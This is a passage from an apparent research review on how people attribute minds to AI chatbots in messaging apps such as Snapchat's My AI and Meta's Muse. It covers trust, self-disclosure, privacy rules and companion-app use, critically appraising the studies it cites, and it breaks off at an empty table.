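The share of people who think AI has a mind depends heavily on the question. Anthis and colleagues asked American adults in 2023 whether any existing robot or AI was sentient, and one in five said yes. Colombatto and Fleming (2024) asked 300 Americans to rate ChatGPT's capacity for experience from 1 (clearly none) to 100, and 67% gave a rating above 1, which the article counted as attributing some possibility of consciousness. When Dreksler and colleagues asked 838 Americans to estimate the chance that an AI with subjective experience would exist by 2024, the median answer was 5%.

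These results conflict less than they seem to. Someone who thinks it about 5% likely that ChatGPT feels anything could answer "no" to the first question and mark a 5 on the second, which would count them in the 67%. That figure is best read as the share who wouldn't rule out that ChatGPT feels something. In the same study, more frequent users attributed more experience to ChatGPT, though people who already found it impressive may use it more.

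A survey question can also combine separate ideas. In 2025 the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked people in many countries whether they had ever felt that an AI truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious. More than a third said yes, but that could include people who had felt understood by a chatbot and never thought it conscious.

All these questions are about experience rather than goals. A user could be certain that Muse feels nothing and still believe that it is trying to get her to spend more. Surveys about consciousness are therefore weak evidence of how many people attribute intentions to the agents that message them. Half of Day's participants sensed an agenda, which is more relevant evidence, but that half was only 11 people.

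### Wanting as a shorthand

Most of this evidence can be interpreted without assuming that anyone holds false beliefs. People can talk about what an agent wants as a way of predicting its behaviour, as in Dennett's intentional stance. Yun and colleagues take a similar view, using the term "pragmatic anthropomorphism" for engaging with a chatbot as a social partner while remaining aware that it is artificial. Their participants thanked Day and explained themselves to it while knowing it was a program.

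The shorthand was often accurate. A participant who said that vertical Day "wants depth" had summarised its instructions rather well, and could use the summary to choose which version suited his mood. Telling him about the system prompt would hardly have improved his predictions. This also explains why people kept talking about Day's wants after the reveal. They had learned where the goals came from, but Day still behaved as though it had them.

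The shorthand works less well when people extend it beyond what the design supports. One participant thought she had hurt Day's feelings and needed to make up for it. Others tried to train a strategy that was fixed. Aten's questions to Muse similarly made sense only if Muse knew how it had got the information. The shorthand can also lead people to attribute a goal to the wrong party, as when a message that Meta designed to bring users back looks like Muse taking an interest in them.

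Researchers could distinguish figures of speech from belief by asking people for predictions that would differ between the two. For example, they could describe a chatbot that keeps no record of earlier conversations and ask whether being rude to it tonight would make it less willing to talk tomorrow. Someone who says no but still says the chatbot "wants" to know more about them is using a figure of speech, while someone who says yes and apologises to it probably believes something more.

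## Trust and self-disclosure

People can decide how much to rely on an agent, and what to tell it, without deciding whether it wants anything, but their view of its mind may still affect both decisions. For example, someone who thinks Muse can plan might give it more work, and someone who thinks it can feel might be kinder to it. Researchers have tested both ideas in experiments involving money.

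### Sending money to a robot

In *Perception of experience influences altruism and perception of agency influences trust*, Oudah, Makovi and colleagues (2024) had Americans play two standard economic games with robots and paid the participants partly according to how much money they ended up with.

In the dictator game, one player gets some money and decides how much of it to give to the other. The other player has no say and returns nothing, so the gift measures altruism. The trust game starts in the same way, except that the experimenters triple whatever the first player sends, and the receiver then chooses how much to return. If a player with 100 cents sends 60, the receiver gets 180. The first player ends up with 130 cents if the receiver returns half of that, and with 40 if it returns nothing. Because the money is tripled, sending it pays only if the player expects the receiver to return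 more than a third of what it gets. Nobody plays the same receiver twice in the trust game, so a receiver has no reputation to protect.

In the main experiment, 730 people played both games with six robots. They saw only a picture of each robot, ranging from very mechanical to very human, and knew the robots could make decisions. Afterwards they rated how much each robot could feel (experience) and how much it could plan and act (agency). Robots with higher experience ratings got bigger gifts in the dictator game, and robots with higher agency ratings got more money in the trust game. On average, players in the trust game sent more than half their money to every robot except an eerie one that looked almost human.

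Perceived experience accounted for 91% of the variation in gifts, and perceived agency for 65% of the variation in trust-game transfers. The p-values (0.002 and 0.030) are consistent with a regression on only six points, one average per robot. The percentages describe the fit across these averages, so they don't show how well perceived agency predicts what an individual player will do. The slopes, 0.141 for experience and 0.228 for agency, are the extra money per rating point and can't be converted into standard deviations without the individual data.

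Agency ratings also rose with how pleasant people found the robot's face (a correlation of 0.90), so players might simply have trusted the robots they liked looking at. Oudah and colleagues therefore ran another experiment with 150 new people, in which the picture stayed the same and the description changed. One sentence described the robot as able or unable to feel pain, and another described it as able or unable to plan actions and exercise self-control. In the dictator game, people gave more to robots that could supposedly feel, whether or not they could plan. In the trust game, they sent more to robots that could supposedly plan, whether or not they could feel. This is good evidence that perceived agency can cause trust, at least in this game.

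Still, telling players that a robot can't plan or control itself comes close to telling them that it can't decide to pay them back. Players who sent it less money may have been making a sensible inference about the game rather than showing a more general reluctance to trust. The descriptions also seem to have mattered more than the face. Oudah and colleagues repeated the experiment with two pictures, one much more human-like than the other, and found no significant difference between them in either game. An agent's row in the inbox might also matter less to people who have a clear idea of what the agent can do.

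Placement could raise trust in this way only by first raising perceived agency, so its effect on trust would probably be smaller than its effect on agency. If listing an agent among someone's contacts raised perceived agency by 0.2 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of agency raised trust by 0.5 standard deviations, trust would rise by 0.1 standard deviations. Researchers would need nearly 1,600 people in each of two groups for an 80% chance of detecting that increase.

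The game also simplifies trust by having a single partner, who both receives the money and decides what to return. A user who tells Muse her travel dates relies on Muse to find a good hotel and on Meta to handle the dates properly. She could be right that Muse plans well and still not know how Meta treats her data.

### Four weeks with My AI

*Trust as a Situated User State in Social LLM-Based Chatbots* (Landerberg, Flatmo and Said, 2026) examines trust in My AI, a chatbot that appears in Snapchat users' inboxes. The researchers recruited 27 Swedes and Norwegians aged 18 to 30 who used Snapchat regularly but had little experience of My AI. Participants used the bot however they liked for four weeks in 2024 and answered open questions online after one week, halfway through and at the end. Twenty-five completed all three rounds. Two of the researchers sorted the 1,126 responses into themes.

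Participants trusted My AI's answers when little was at stake. Most found it useful for recommendations and everyday advice, but many were reluctant to use it for scientific or complicated questions because it gave no sources they could check.

Their expectations also mattered. People who approached My AI as a search tool compared it with other AI systems and were often disappointed, while people who thought of it as a social chatbot were more tolerant of imprecise answers. This suggests that listing an agent among friends may raise trust without making the agent more reliable, because people who expect a chat partner may forgive mistakes they would hold against a reference tool. But participants were not assigned these expectations, so the more tolerant ones may have been easier to please in the first place.

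Placement had opposite effects on different people. Some said that having My AI in a familiar app made it feel natural and easy to start using. Others were more suspicious because the app was Snapchat, which they saw as a commercial platform trying to profit from their data. One woman complained that the bot kept sending her adverts. Landerberg and colleagues use "some" to mean a quarter to a half of participants, or 7 to 13 people here. If the two reactions are about equally common, they could cancel out in an experiment that reports only average trust, and placement would appear to have no effect.

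Many participants described My AI as polite and friendly. Several said they instinctively greeted it or were polite to it even though they knew it was a chatbot, as CASA predicts. But too much warmth made some participants trust it less. One man thought it was there to stroke his ego, and one woman felt that it was pretending to be her friend while trying, not very subtly, to figure her out. Human-like design also had mixed effects on trust in the 2025 experiment with 2,400 people, where design choices that raised trust in some countries, such as Brazil, could lower it in others, such as Japan.

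Over the month, some people found it easier to message My AI and discovered new uses for it. Others grew more critical as they noticed errors or commercial content, and several said they would stop using it after the study. No participant described a strong bond with the bot. Even if the 27 participants had been a random sample, that would be compatible with about one user in ten forming such a bond, which would be a great many people on an app as large as Snapchat.

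The researchers recruited participants through their own personal and professional networks, and then through those people's contacts, so the sample was not random. The study also had no comparison group that used the same bot in a separate app. One woman said after a month that the threshold for talking to My AI was lower, but the change may have come from the bot's place in the chat list or just from a month of practice.

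Another difficulty is that Landerberg and colleagues took their questions from earlier research on trust. They asked about ability, human-likeness, privacy, risk and the platform, and they report the same factors as shaping trust. The answers show how people think about each factor, but people who had to write about privacy three times in a month probably thought about it more than most Snapchat users do.

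That caution applies particularly to the most common finding, that nearly all the participants were unsure what My AI collected, whether Snap kept their conversations and what it might do with them. Many trusted the bot's recipes but deliberately limited what they told it about their personal lives.

### Somebody who understands, or nobody to judge

Theories of self-disclosure support two opposite predictions about AI agents. One is that people will tell an agent more than they would tell a person, because it can't judge them or gossip. The other is that people will tell more to an agent that seems human, because it seems to understand them.

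*Tell me, what are you most afraid of?* (Stock, Schlögl and Groth, 2023) reviews why making an agent more human-like might increase or decrease self-disclosure. People tend to disclose something when they expect benefits such as relief, closeness or help to outweigh risks such as rejection or embarrassment. An agent that can't judge reduces the risks, and one that seems to understand increases the benefits. Making an agent more human-like may increase both the benefits and the risks, since an agent that seems able to sympathise may also seem able to disapprove. Whether it leads to more disclosure therefore depends on the person and what they have to disclose. Someone who wants comfort after a break-up may prefer a warm, human-seeming agent, whereas someone with an embarrassing rash may prefer one that seems less human.

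The best-known evidence for the first prediction is *It's Only a Computer* (2014), by Gale Lucas, Jonathan Gratch and colleagues, in which people talked to an animated interviewer on a screen. The researchers told some participants that a computer controlled the interviewer and others that a person did. Those who believed a computer was in control reported less fear of disclosing personal information and made less effort to create a good impression. They also showed sadness more intensely, and observers rated them as more willing to disclose.

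This experiment manipulated people's beliefs about who was listening, and the same question of source orientation arises in an inbox. If being listed among friends makes an agent seem more like a person, it could remove some of the advantage that Lucas and colleagues found. Users could also feel safe for the wrong reason, because My AI may be "only a computer" but Snap, the company that runs it, is not.

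In a 2018 experiment by Annabell Ho, Jeff Hancock and Adam Miner, participants discussed either feelings or facts with a partner they believed to be a chatbot or a person. Talking about feelings had the same emotional, relational and psychological effects whichever they believed. This supports the idea that people respond to a chatbot much as they do to a person, but with only about a hundred participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. Equal benefits also don't show that people would tell a chatbot the same things as a person, or confide in it as often.

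### A face and a greatest fear

Stock and colleagues tested a compromise between the two predictions, which they took from earlier work by Matthew Pickard and Catherine Roster. It predicts that people should tell a chatbot most when it has no face or only a slightly human one, because a very human face brings back the fear of judgement. They randomly assigned 178 people, mostly from German-speaking countries and under 35, to one of three text chatbots. Sixty saw a stylised photo of a woman, 66 saw a drawing of a robot, and 52 saw no figure. The chatbots asked identically worded questions, including four open questions about what people liked doing with friends or family, what they most disliked about their looks, what scared them most, and why they loved someone.

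The researchers measured breadth of disclosure by counting words. For depth, they scored each answer from 1 to 5 on twelve features, such as shame, concrete details and admissions of failure. The results went against the hypothesis. When asked about their greatest fear, people gave the woman longer and deeper answers than they gave the robot or the chatbot with no figure. The difference in depth was about 0.6 standard deviations compared with the robot and 0.4 compared with no figure. On the other three open questions, the figure made no significant difference to depth or length.

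With 16 comparisons (the woman against two alternatives, on four questions and two measures), about one should be significant at the 5% level by chance alone. Only the difference in depth between the woman and the robot (p = 0.002) would remain significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. The robot also got the most blank or evasive answers (10 of 66 users, against 6 of 60 for the woman and 6 of 52 for the chatbot with no figure), but these numbers are too small to mean much.

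People who saw the woman claimed to have offered their seat to a stranger more often than people who saw no figure. Stock and colleagues treat this as a difference in disclosure, but people trying to make a good impression would say the same thing, so the result fits the older worry about faces better than they suggest. A human face may lead people to admit their fears but also to exaggerate their good manners, and measuring only how much they say would not detect that loss of honesty.

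Stock and colleagues suggest that their results differ from earlier ones because people typed instead of speaking, answered in private and saw a still picture instead of an animated face. An agent in an inbox shares these features, so this experiment resembles My AI or Muse more closely than Lucas's interviewer does. However, the chatbots were surveys that people reached through a link on social media, not threads listed alongside their chats with friends.

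### A stranger that forgets

Most messaging apps keep each conversation as one continuous thread, so an agent there has a history with its user, and old messages are visible above new ones. In *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025) compared a chatbot that had a history with its user to one that claimed to forget.

The 127 American participants each chatted with either a "familiar" or a "stranger" chatbot for a few minutes on two days. The familiar chatbot introduced itself as a friendly companion that would get to know its user, and it displayed the previous conversation on the second day. The stranger chatbot said that it didn't know the user, would remember nothing and could therefore stay free of judgement. Both chatbots asked about loneliness and broken relationships on one day and about topics such as films,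 music and cooking on the other, in random order.

When the loneliness questions came first, people felt more comfortable telling the stranger than the familiar chatbot (5.9 versus 5.2 on a scale of 1 to 7; 95% confidence interval for the difference 0.14 to 1.31). When the conversation about films and cooking came first, comfort no longer differed significantly. People then enjoyed the loneliness conversation more with the familiar chatbot and had a stronger wish to keep using it. Participants said the easy topics had helped them open up later. Human relationships normally develop in a similar way, from small talk to more private matters.

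The evidence for these differences is at most suggestive. Each combination of chatbot and order had only about 32 people, and the researchers compared six outcomes in several ways, so a p-value of 0.016 for comfort is not very strong evidence. Cox and colleagues also measured how people felt about disclosing rather than what they disclosed. The stranger got longer answers (84 words against 71), but the difference was not significant. Ratings of honesty averaged 6.5 out of 7, so neither chatbot had much room to score higher.

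If the pattern holds, people may respond to an agent in their inbox as they would to a familiar chatbot. They might be uneasy if it asked about their love life in its first message, but less so after weeks of messages about recipes and train times. Muse's advertised uses in Instagram, such as turning saved videos into grocery lists, involve the kind of easy topics that come first in this sequence. This could happen without anyone planning it. Whether disclosure keeps deepening over months is a question for research on companion apps.

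Some people were comfortable with the stranger chatbot because they thought it kept nothing. One said they had "YOLO'd and shared personal info" because it wouldn't remember. Another was happy to be honest because they thought it wasn't collecting and saving anyone's thoughts. But the researchers saved the messages from both chatbots to fix technical problems and count words. They didn't read the messages, and an ethics board approved the study. Even so, these participants were comfortable because of the chatbot's statement about its own memory, which didn't cover the researchers' records.

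Several people distrusted the familiar chatbot because of the same familiarity that led others to trust it. One thought that it was getting friendly but "just harvesting some info", and another felt uneasy that a bot could pass on what it heard. Perceived agency may therefore have opposite effects on trust and self-disclosure, since an agent that remembers and acts is more useful for booking a hotel but riskier to tell about an affair.

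### What people tell bots in messaging apps

The field evidence fits this split between relying on a bot and confiding in it. The young Scandinavians took My AI's cooking advice but limited what they told it about themselves. The students in Lahore relied on it for homework but were reluctant to ask it about menstruation. But people do confide in bots inside messaging apps when the setting calls for it. Study participants discussed a stressful event with Lee and Hahn's chatbot Allen on Facebook Messenger. The bot asked them directly, so this shows that people can confide in a bot but not that they would do so unasked.

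None of these studies compared what people told a bot in an inbox with what they told the same bot elsewhere. Considering each party who might learn a secret separately helps predict the difference.

People who say that a bot can't judge them are thinking of the agent itself as the listener. Placing the agent among human contacts should matter here only if it makes the agent seem more like a person. A more practical worry is that other people with access to the phone might see the chat. An agent in the inbox appears in a list that family members might scroll through, and its replies may show up as notifications. But some users, like the women in Lahore who hid chats on WhatsApp, have more practice at hiding a chat than at hiding an app. People most easily forget that the company is also a listener, because it doesn't appear in the list. It is also the only one of the three that can use a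 secret to choose adverts.

Telling a secret to My AI instead of a friend is reasonable for someone who worries that the friend will gossip, but not for someone who worries about a company building a profile of her. Researchers who measure only how much people disclose can't tell whether users have weighed these risks correctly.

### The same row under different rules

People learn what to expect of a messaging app mainly by using it with friends. The privacy philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues that people judge whether information is handled properly by the norms of the setting where they shared it. For example, they may accept a doctor passing a test result to a specialist but be outraged if the doctor passes it to an employer. A list of private chats has its own norms, and an agent's thread in that list appears to be covered by them.

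Snapchat became known for messages that disappear, and under Snap's *Privacy Policy* (2026), in force since 21 September, this is still the default between friends. Chats with My AI follow different rules, even though the chatbot's profile looks like any other user's, as Common Sense Media's *My AI* points out.

| | Chat with a friend | Chat with My AI |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | By default within 24 hours after everyone has opened it | Users can delete it; the policy sets no time limit |
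| Choosing content | Snap doesn't use it | Snap uses it |
| Choosing ads | Snap doesn't use it | Snap uses it, according to Common Sense Media |
| Who could keep a copy | The friend, for example by taking a screenshot | Snap |

Snap says that if someone talks to My AI about a favourite espresso machine, it may highlight coffee shops on the map when that person visits a new city. It also uses conversations with My AI to improve the bot's answers. Snap's promise not to personalise anything from private messages covers only messages that users send to friends. A message about something more sensitive, such as a pregnancy test, would therefore have more protection in a chat with a sister than in the My AI chat listed above it. Better Internet for Kids adds that Snapchat saves the user's location along with messages to the bot, unless the user has already turned off location sharing.

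Friends can also pass on what users tell them, but users have spent years learning how discreet each friend is. They have to read the policy to learn how My AI handles what they tell it. Snap has added repeated warnings, but according to Common Sense Media, these remind users that My AI's answers may be biased, incorrect, harmful or misleading. They help users judge the bot's advice, but not how it handles their data.

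Meta's rules on using conversations for advertising differ between its agents. Since 16 December 2025 the company has used conversations with Meta AI to help choose the ads and recommendations that people see, as Roytburg (2025) reported when Meta announced the change. Gizmodo's *Meta’s New Privacy Policy Opens Up AI Chats for Targeted Ads* notes that the data explicitly include people's prompts. PolitiFact found in November 2025 that users could not switch Meta AI off in Instagram or Facebook, and that on WhatsApp they had to do so separately for each chat. Meta says that Muse does not share conversations with the company's ad systems. If someone in Mexico asks both agents about running shoes on Instagram, Meta can therefore use the question to Meta AI to help choose ads but, by its own account, not the question to Muse.

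Meta made its promise about Muse at the September launch, more than two months before Muse became available in the Instagram inbox. The promise covers conversations with Muse and the data Muse stores, but not everything Muse users do on Instagram. The same December 2025 policy change also expanded what Instagram collects about people's connections and interactions, on and off Meta's products, according to Open Terms Archive's *Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*.

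A company that doesn't share conversations with advertisers may still store them. TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) describes internal instructions under which Muse maps its users and their contacts, including people who don't use Muse, and shares anonymised insights across its system. Meta has promised a version for later in 2026 that will encrypt a person's data and conversations with a key only that person holds, so that Meta can't read them. That would be a substantial protection, and the promise implies that the ordinary version lacks it. For now, users can tell Muse to forget particular things.

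Muse can help Instagram users catch up on conversations they have missed, which also involves reading what other people have disclosed to them. *Meta glisse Muse dans vos messages privés d'Instagram* (Tinah F., 2026) reports Meta's assurance that users must approve anything before Muse sends or posts it. That rule doesn't cover summaries, because Muse only has to read messages to summarise them. A friend who writes to someone about his divorce has agreed to tell that person, and may never learn that an agent summarised the message. Liv raised the same problem in group chats, but there the members could see the agent. Tinah F. finds Meta's guarantees encouraging but argues that they need independent checking, which is reasonable given how hard it was to establish what Muse had read on Jason Aten's Mac.

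### Whether people are actually misled

It is easy to show that the rules differ, but much harder to show that users get them wrong. They plausibly could, since someone who has watched thousands of Snapchat messages vanish has good reason to think that messages in Snapchat vanish. But participants in the My AI study mostly said they didn't know whether their chats were private, rather than mistakenly believing they were, and held back as a result. Some also distrusted My AI because it was in Snapchat, so they did not carry over the trust they had in chats with friends.

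This evidence can't rule out the mechanism, because the survey questions prompted people to think about privacy. A user who is upset at one in the morning and messages an AI agent listed below her best friend has had no such prompt, and her habits may matter more than anything she would say if asked. Cox's participants also readily accepted reassurance about memory, though the chatbot gave it in words, while a messaging app would only imply it by making the agent look like a human contact.

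An experiment could measure the error directly by randomly assigning people to use the same agent either as a thread among their contacts or in a separate app, then asking them factual questions with known answers, such as whether the company deletes conversations after a day and whether it may use them to choose ads. Researchers would count "I don't know" separately from wrong answers, because unsure users may hold back things that confidently wrong users have no reason to withhold. If 40% of people using the separate app and 50% of those using the thread wrongly believed that the company deleted their messages, about 385 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

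The same participants could choose which of several prepared messages they would be willing to send, from a dinner request to a question about a medical symptom. If the inbox led to more wrong answers and more willingness to send the medical question, and correcting the mistake removed the extra willingness, the placement would have misled participants about privacy. If they were more willing to send the medical question while knowing exactly what the company did with it, they would have found the inbox more convenient for asking it.

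## What companion apps show about long use

Few of the studies described so far followed anyone for more than a couple of months, but an agent can stay in an inbox for years. The people with the longest experience of talking to chatbots are users of companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI, whose main product is a continuing relationship with a chatbot. Studying them can show how attachment, trust and self-disclosure develop over time. But they went looking for a companion, whereas Snapchat users got My AI without asking for it, so findings about companion app users may not apply to people with an agent in their inbox.

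### Seeing a mind and feeling better

For *Chatbots as Social Companions* (2023), Guingrich and Graziano surveyed 82 regular Replika users, recruited through the app's Reddit forum, and 135 British and American adults who didn't use it. The survey took place in early 2023. Users rated how their relationship with the chatbot had affected them, from 1 (very harmful) to 7 (very helpful), and non-users rated how they thought such a relationship would affect them. Users' ratings averaged 5.2 for social interactions, 4.8 for relationships with family and friends and 5.6 for self-esteem, compared with 3.9, 3.8 and 4.2 among non-users. The non-users' averages are all close to 4, the neutral point, although the article's summary describes them as viewing such relationships as harmful.

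Users also attributed more feeling (3.6 against 2.0) and more consciousness (4.0 against 3.0) to Replika than non-users did, but no more agency. The more human-like people thought Replika was, the more benefit they reported, with a correlation of 0.52 among users and 0.50 among non-users. The non-users were only imagining a relationship, so their correlation can't reflect anything Replika had done for them. People who are optimistic about chatbots probably rate both highly, and this could also explain much of the correlation among users.

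People who found Replika useless had presumably left the forum. Those who stayed could be extremely grateful, and one wrote that caring for their Replika had probably prevented their suicide twice. Even these users were, on average, neutral about the idea of depending on the chatbot a lot.

*Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2026) compared 101 Replika users with 101 ChatGPT users. All had used their chatbot for more than three hours a week for at least a month.

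| Average rating | Replika users | ChatGPT users | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much mind the chatbot has | 5.74 | 3.81 | 1.19 |
| Affective trust, such as willingness to admit one's worst mistakes to it | 5.74 | 4.03 | 1.20 |
| Cognitive trust, such as willingness to take its advice about work | 4.56 | 4.49 | 0.05 |
| Tendency to anthropomorphise machines in general | 3.85 | 2.98 | 0.50 |

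Replika users were much more willing to confide in their chatbot but no more willing to rely on its advice. My AI users, by contrast, trusted its recipes but told it little about themselves.

The comparison can't establish what Replika does to people. As the last row of the table shows, its users see more mind in machines generally, and this may be why they chose it. That tendency alone can't explain the whole gap in perceived mind. Even if each standard deviation of the tendency added a full standard deviation of perceived mind in the chatbot, it would account for only 0.5 of the 1.19 standard deviations. But Replika users also reported more depression, and 28% of them believed that some AI is already sentient, compared with 9% of ChatGPT users. Months with a Replika could also have strengthened their general tendency to anthropomorphise.

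Replika and ChatGPT users overlapped in how they used the apps. Replika users ranked "assistant" as highly as "partner" among the roles they gave it, and Manoli and colleagues cite research in which around a fifth of ChatGPT users treated it as a companion. An agent marketed for booking travel could therefore become a confidant for some users.

### When researchers choose the chatbot

Random assignment avoids comparing people who want a companion with people who don't. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 adults to chat with Replika or play word games, such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. They paid participants and checked screenshots to make sure participants kept going, and 155 finished.

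The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health (measured by a questionnaire about belonging and relationships) or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. With 78 people in one group and 77 in the other, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 0.45 standard deviations or more. The trial is therefore good evidence against a large average benefit or harm within three weeks, but it could have missed a small one.

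People who wanted someone to talk to at that moment saw more of a mind in Replika (a correlation of 0.40), but loneliness at the start did not predict this (0.03). This refines Epley and colleagues' idea that a wish for company leads people to anthropomorphise. A lonely person who has given up on company may be less inclined to see a person in the chatbot than a sociable person who wants to talk when no friends are available. This could matter when AI agents are placed among human contacts, because people often open their inbox when they want to talk to somebody.

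People who anthropomorphised Replika more also reported that it had affected their relationships more, mostly for the better, but their scores on the social health questionnaire showed no corresponding difference. In the control group, people who attributed more of a mind to the word games also reported more effect from them, although the link was weaker, so some participants may give higher ratings to everything.

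Four weeks after the trial, 22% of the Replika group had used the app again, compared with 62% of the word-game group. Apparently, most people who were assigned a companion app didn't want one. Guingrich and Graziano also describe a 2021 study in which Croes and Antheunis had 118 people talk to a chatbot called Mitsuku seven times over three weeks. Over time, participants liked it less and told it less about themselves, and at the end they did not consider it a friend. In a five-week study by Chandra and colleagues, however, people asked to discuss personal matters with an assistant such as ChatGPT or Copilot became more attached to it, though not more dependent on it.

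The largest of these trials came from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. About seven in ten had never used a companion chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which differed in mode (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice) and topic (anything they liked, a set personal question each day, or a set impersonal one).

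In the article's March 2025 version, loneliness fell slightly across the whole sample, but so did the time people spent socialising. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could have caused both changes. For the same amount of daily use, people with either voice ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than people who typed. Those advantages disappeared among heavy users. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness but less dependence than open-ended ones.

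These differences between groups are less secure than random assignment suggests. The researchers adjusted for how long people used ChatGPT each day, but the assigned version affected how long they used it. People with the expressive voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day and people who typed averaged 4.4. Someone who typed for ten minutes a day was therefore an unusually keen user for their group, more so than someone who spoke for ten minutes. Because these two people aren't similar, the adjustment can create a difference between the versions or hide one.

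The most consistent result was that people who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier, socialised less, and reported more dependence and more compulsive use, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. The coefficients were small, from 0.03 for loneliness to 0.10 for dependence, and dependence had started near the bottom of its scale (1.45 out of 5). Participants chose how much to use ChatGPT beyond the minimum, and someone having a bad month may well talk to a chatbot more and see friends less without the chatbot causing either.

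### A year with Character.AI

None of these trials lasted more than five weeks. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, an app on which people talk to invented or borrowed characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. By then 108 had stopped using the app.

Heavier use at the start predicted heavier use a year later. It also predicted more use for companionship and more self-disclosure, even when the researchers accounted for the starting levels of both. Early self-disclosure didn't predict heavier use later. People who stay seem to get into the habit of talking to the chatbot and then tell it more, rather than becoming regular users because they confided in it. The Mitsuku participants told their chatbot less each week, which is compatible with this pattern because most of them would probably have stopped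 if nobody had asked them to continue.

The pattern also appeared among people who had not come for companionship, which is the finding most relevant to an inbox. Someone who begins by asking an agent for recipes may talk to it about her marriage a year later, without ever deciding to use a companion. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (Neugnot-Cerioli, 2026), a synthesis of expert opinion on teenagers and chatbots, makes the same argument about general-purpose chatbots and therefore recommends judging systems by their behavior rather than their marketing.

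Zhang and colleagues also found that people with heavier or more personal use at the follow-up spent less time with others in person, and that people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. They interpret this as companions displacing human company. The link is weak. One standard deviation more use was associated with 0.17 standard deviations less time with people, and one standard deviation less time with people with roughly 0.15 standard deviations lower well-being. Multiplying the two gives a drop in well-being of about 0.03 standard deviations through reduced time with people.

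The direction of causation is also uncertain, because all three measurements came from the same follow-up survey. For example, moving to a new city could cause a user to see fewer friends, feel worse and have more free evenings for Character.AI. In addition, 63% of the original participants didn't return, and heavy users and people with high well-being were especially likely to be missing. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but that can't establish what happened to the people who didn't return.

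### Guilt towards a program

Averages can hide a few people with strong attachments. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 3,930 Reddit posts about chatbots that, according to a language model, were probably written by teenagers aged 13 to 17. These users could feel guilt or grief even when they knew a chatbot was artificial.

One user felt guilty about pursuing someone at school, as though this would hurt the chatbot, despite knowing it wasn't real. Another described a character as dead after an update changed its personality, and a third had a panic attack when the site was down. Some users reported that their chatbot acted upset when they said they would be away, so their guilt was partly a response to how the company had built it. Other posts described benefits. For example, one user practised romantic conversations with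 a chatbot and then found the courage to confess their feelings to a crush.

These posts can't show how common such reactions are. The researchers searched for terms suggesting attachment, distress or overuse, so they mostly found people who were struggling, and contented users had less reason to post. They also did not verify anyone's age. The posts still add to the earlier evidence on belief and behaviour, because these users grieved for a chatbot without believing it was real, much as Nass's participants were polite to a computer without believing it had feelings. Asking users whether they know an agent is a program would therefore not identify the ones who are attached to it.

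Namvarpour and colleagues suggest that a chatbot feels like a partner in a relationship when it responds to what the user has just said, seems to remember a shared past, and appears to be someone with a point of view. An agent in an inbox can easily have the first two qualities. Muse, for example, replies to personal messages, and the messaging thread shows earlier exchanges. But Muse has much less of a point of view than a fictional boyfriend who claims to be jealous. If their account is right, giving Muse moods would do more to create attachment than moving it into the inbox.

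A milder reaction is to feel that chatting with an AI is like talking to a friend. Internet Matters, a British online-safety organisation, surveyed 1,000 British children aged 9 to 17 for *Me, myself and AI* (2025), and 35% of those who had used a chatbot reported this feeling. Chatbot users made up about 64% of the sample. Neugnot-Cerioli repeats the much-quoted 35% as if it covered all children, for whom the figure would be about 22%. Among chatbot users whom the survey classed as vulnerable, because they had special educational needs or a health condition requiring professional help, it was 50%.

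Children who said that using a chatbot "feels like talking to a friend" could have meant that it writes in a chatty way, or that they had become fond of it. Of the children who used chatbots, 12% gave a clearer and more worrying answer, that they did so because they had nobody else to talk to. Among vulnerable children, the share was 23%.

### From chatbots to people

Long use could also change how people treat each other. Guingrich and Graziano (2024), in *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence*, argue that people who perceive an AI as conscious apply the same mental schemas (learned expectations about how others think and behave) to it as they do to humans, so how they treat the AI carries over to how they treat humans. If so, encouraging decent treatment of AI might be worthwhile even if AI feels nothing, because it would protect humans.

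Researchers interviewed 18 families who had used a voice assistant for about a year. Children gave it loud commands and came to use the same tone with friends and relatives. One parent said her son had begun shouting when she didn't listen, because Google responded to shouting. In another study, Replika users' writing gradually became more like their chatbot's.

The parent gave a simpler explanation for the shouting. A child who learns that shouting gets results may try it on his mother without thinking that Google has a mind. In a less expected form of carry-over, seeing a robot as more human seems to have lowered people's regard for humans. Kim and McGill found in 2023 that people who had watched a robot dance were afterwards more willing to accept inhumane treatment of service workers than people who had watched it move objects. In the trial with Replika, people who saw more of a mind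 in the chatbot believed that it had affected their relationships more, but their social health scores did not support that belief.

There is therefore better evidence that habits of speech can spread than that attributing consciousness to an agent spreads them. Putting an agent in an inbox might make these habits easier to transfer. A user who types curt orders to Muse can open her sister's thread seconds later and type in the same reply box, with no change of app to remind her to change her tone. This is a guess, but researchers could test it by comparing the messages people send to friends just after writing to an agent with those they send at other times.

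### Companions by choice and companions by default

People who install a companion app differ from people who find an agent already in their inbox, and both the British survey and a larger Australian one show how much. *Talking to machines* (Herbert, Lister and colleagues, 2026) reports the Australian survey, which covered 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 and was done for eSafety, the country's online safety regulator. In that survey, 17% of children with a diagnosed mental health condition had used an AI companion, compared with 7% of children without any disability.

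The British figures allow a direct comparison of Character.AI with My AI, an agent its users did not seek out. Among vulnerable children, 17% had used Character.AI and 41% had used My AI, compared with 6% and 28% of other children. Multiplying these shares by the numbers surveyed gives the following counts.

| | All children surveyed | Had used Character.AI | Had used My AI |
|---|---|---|---|
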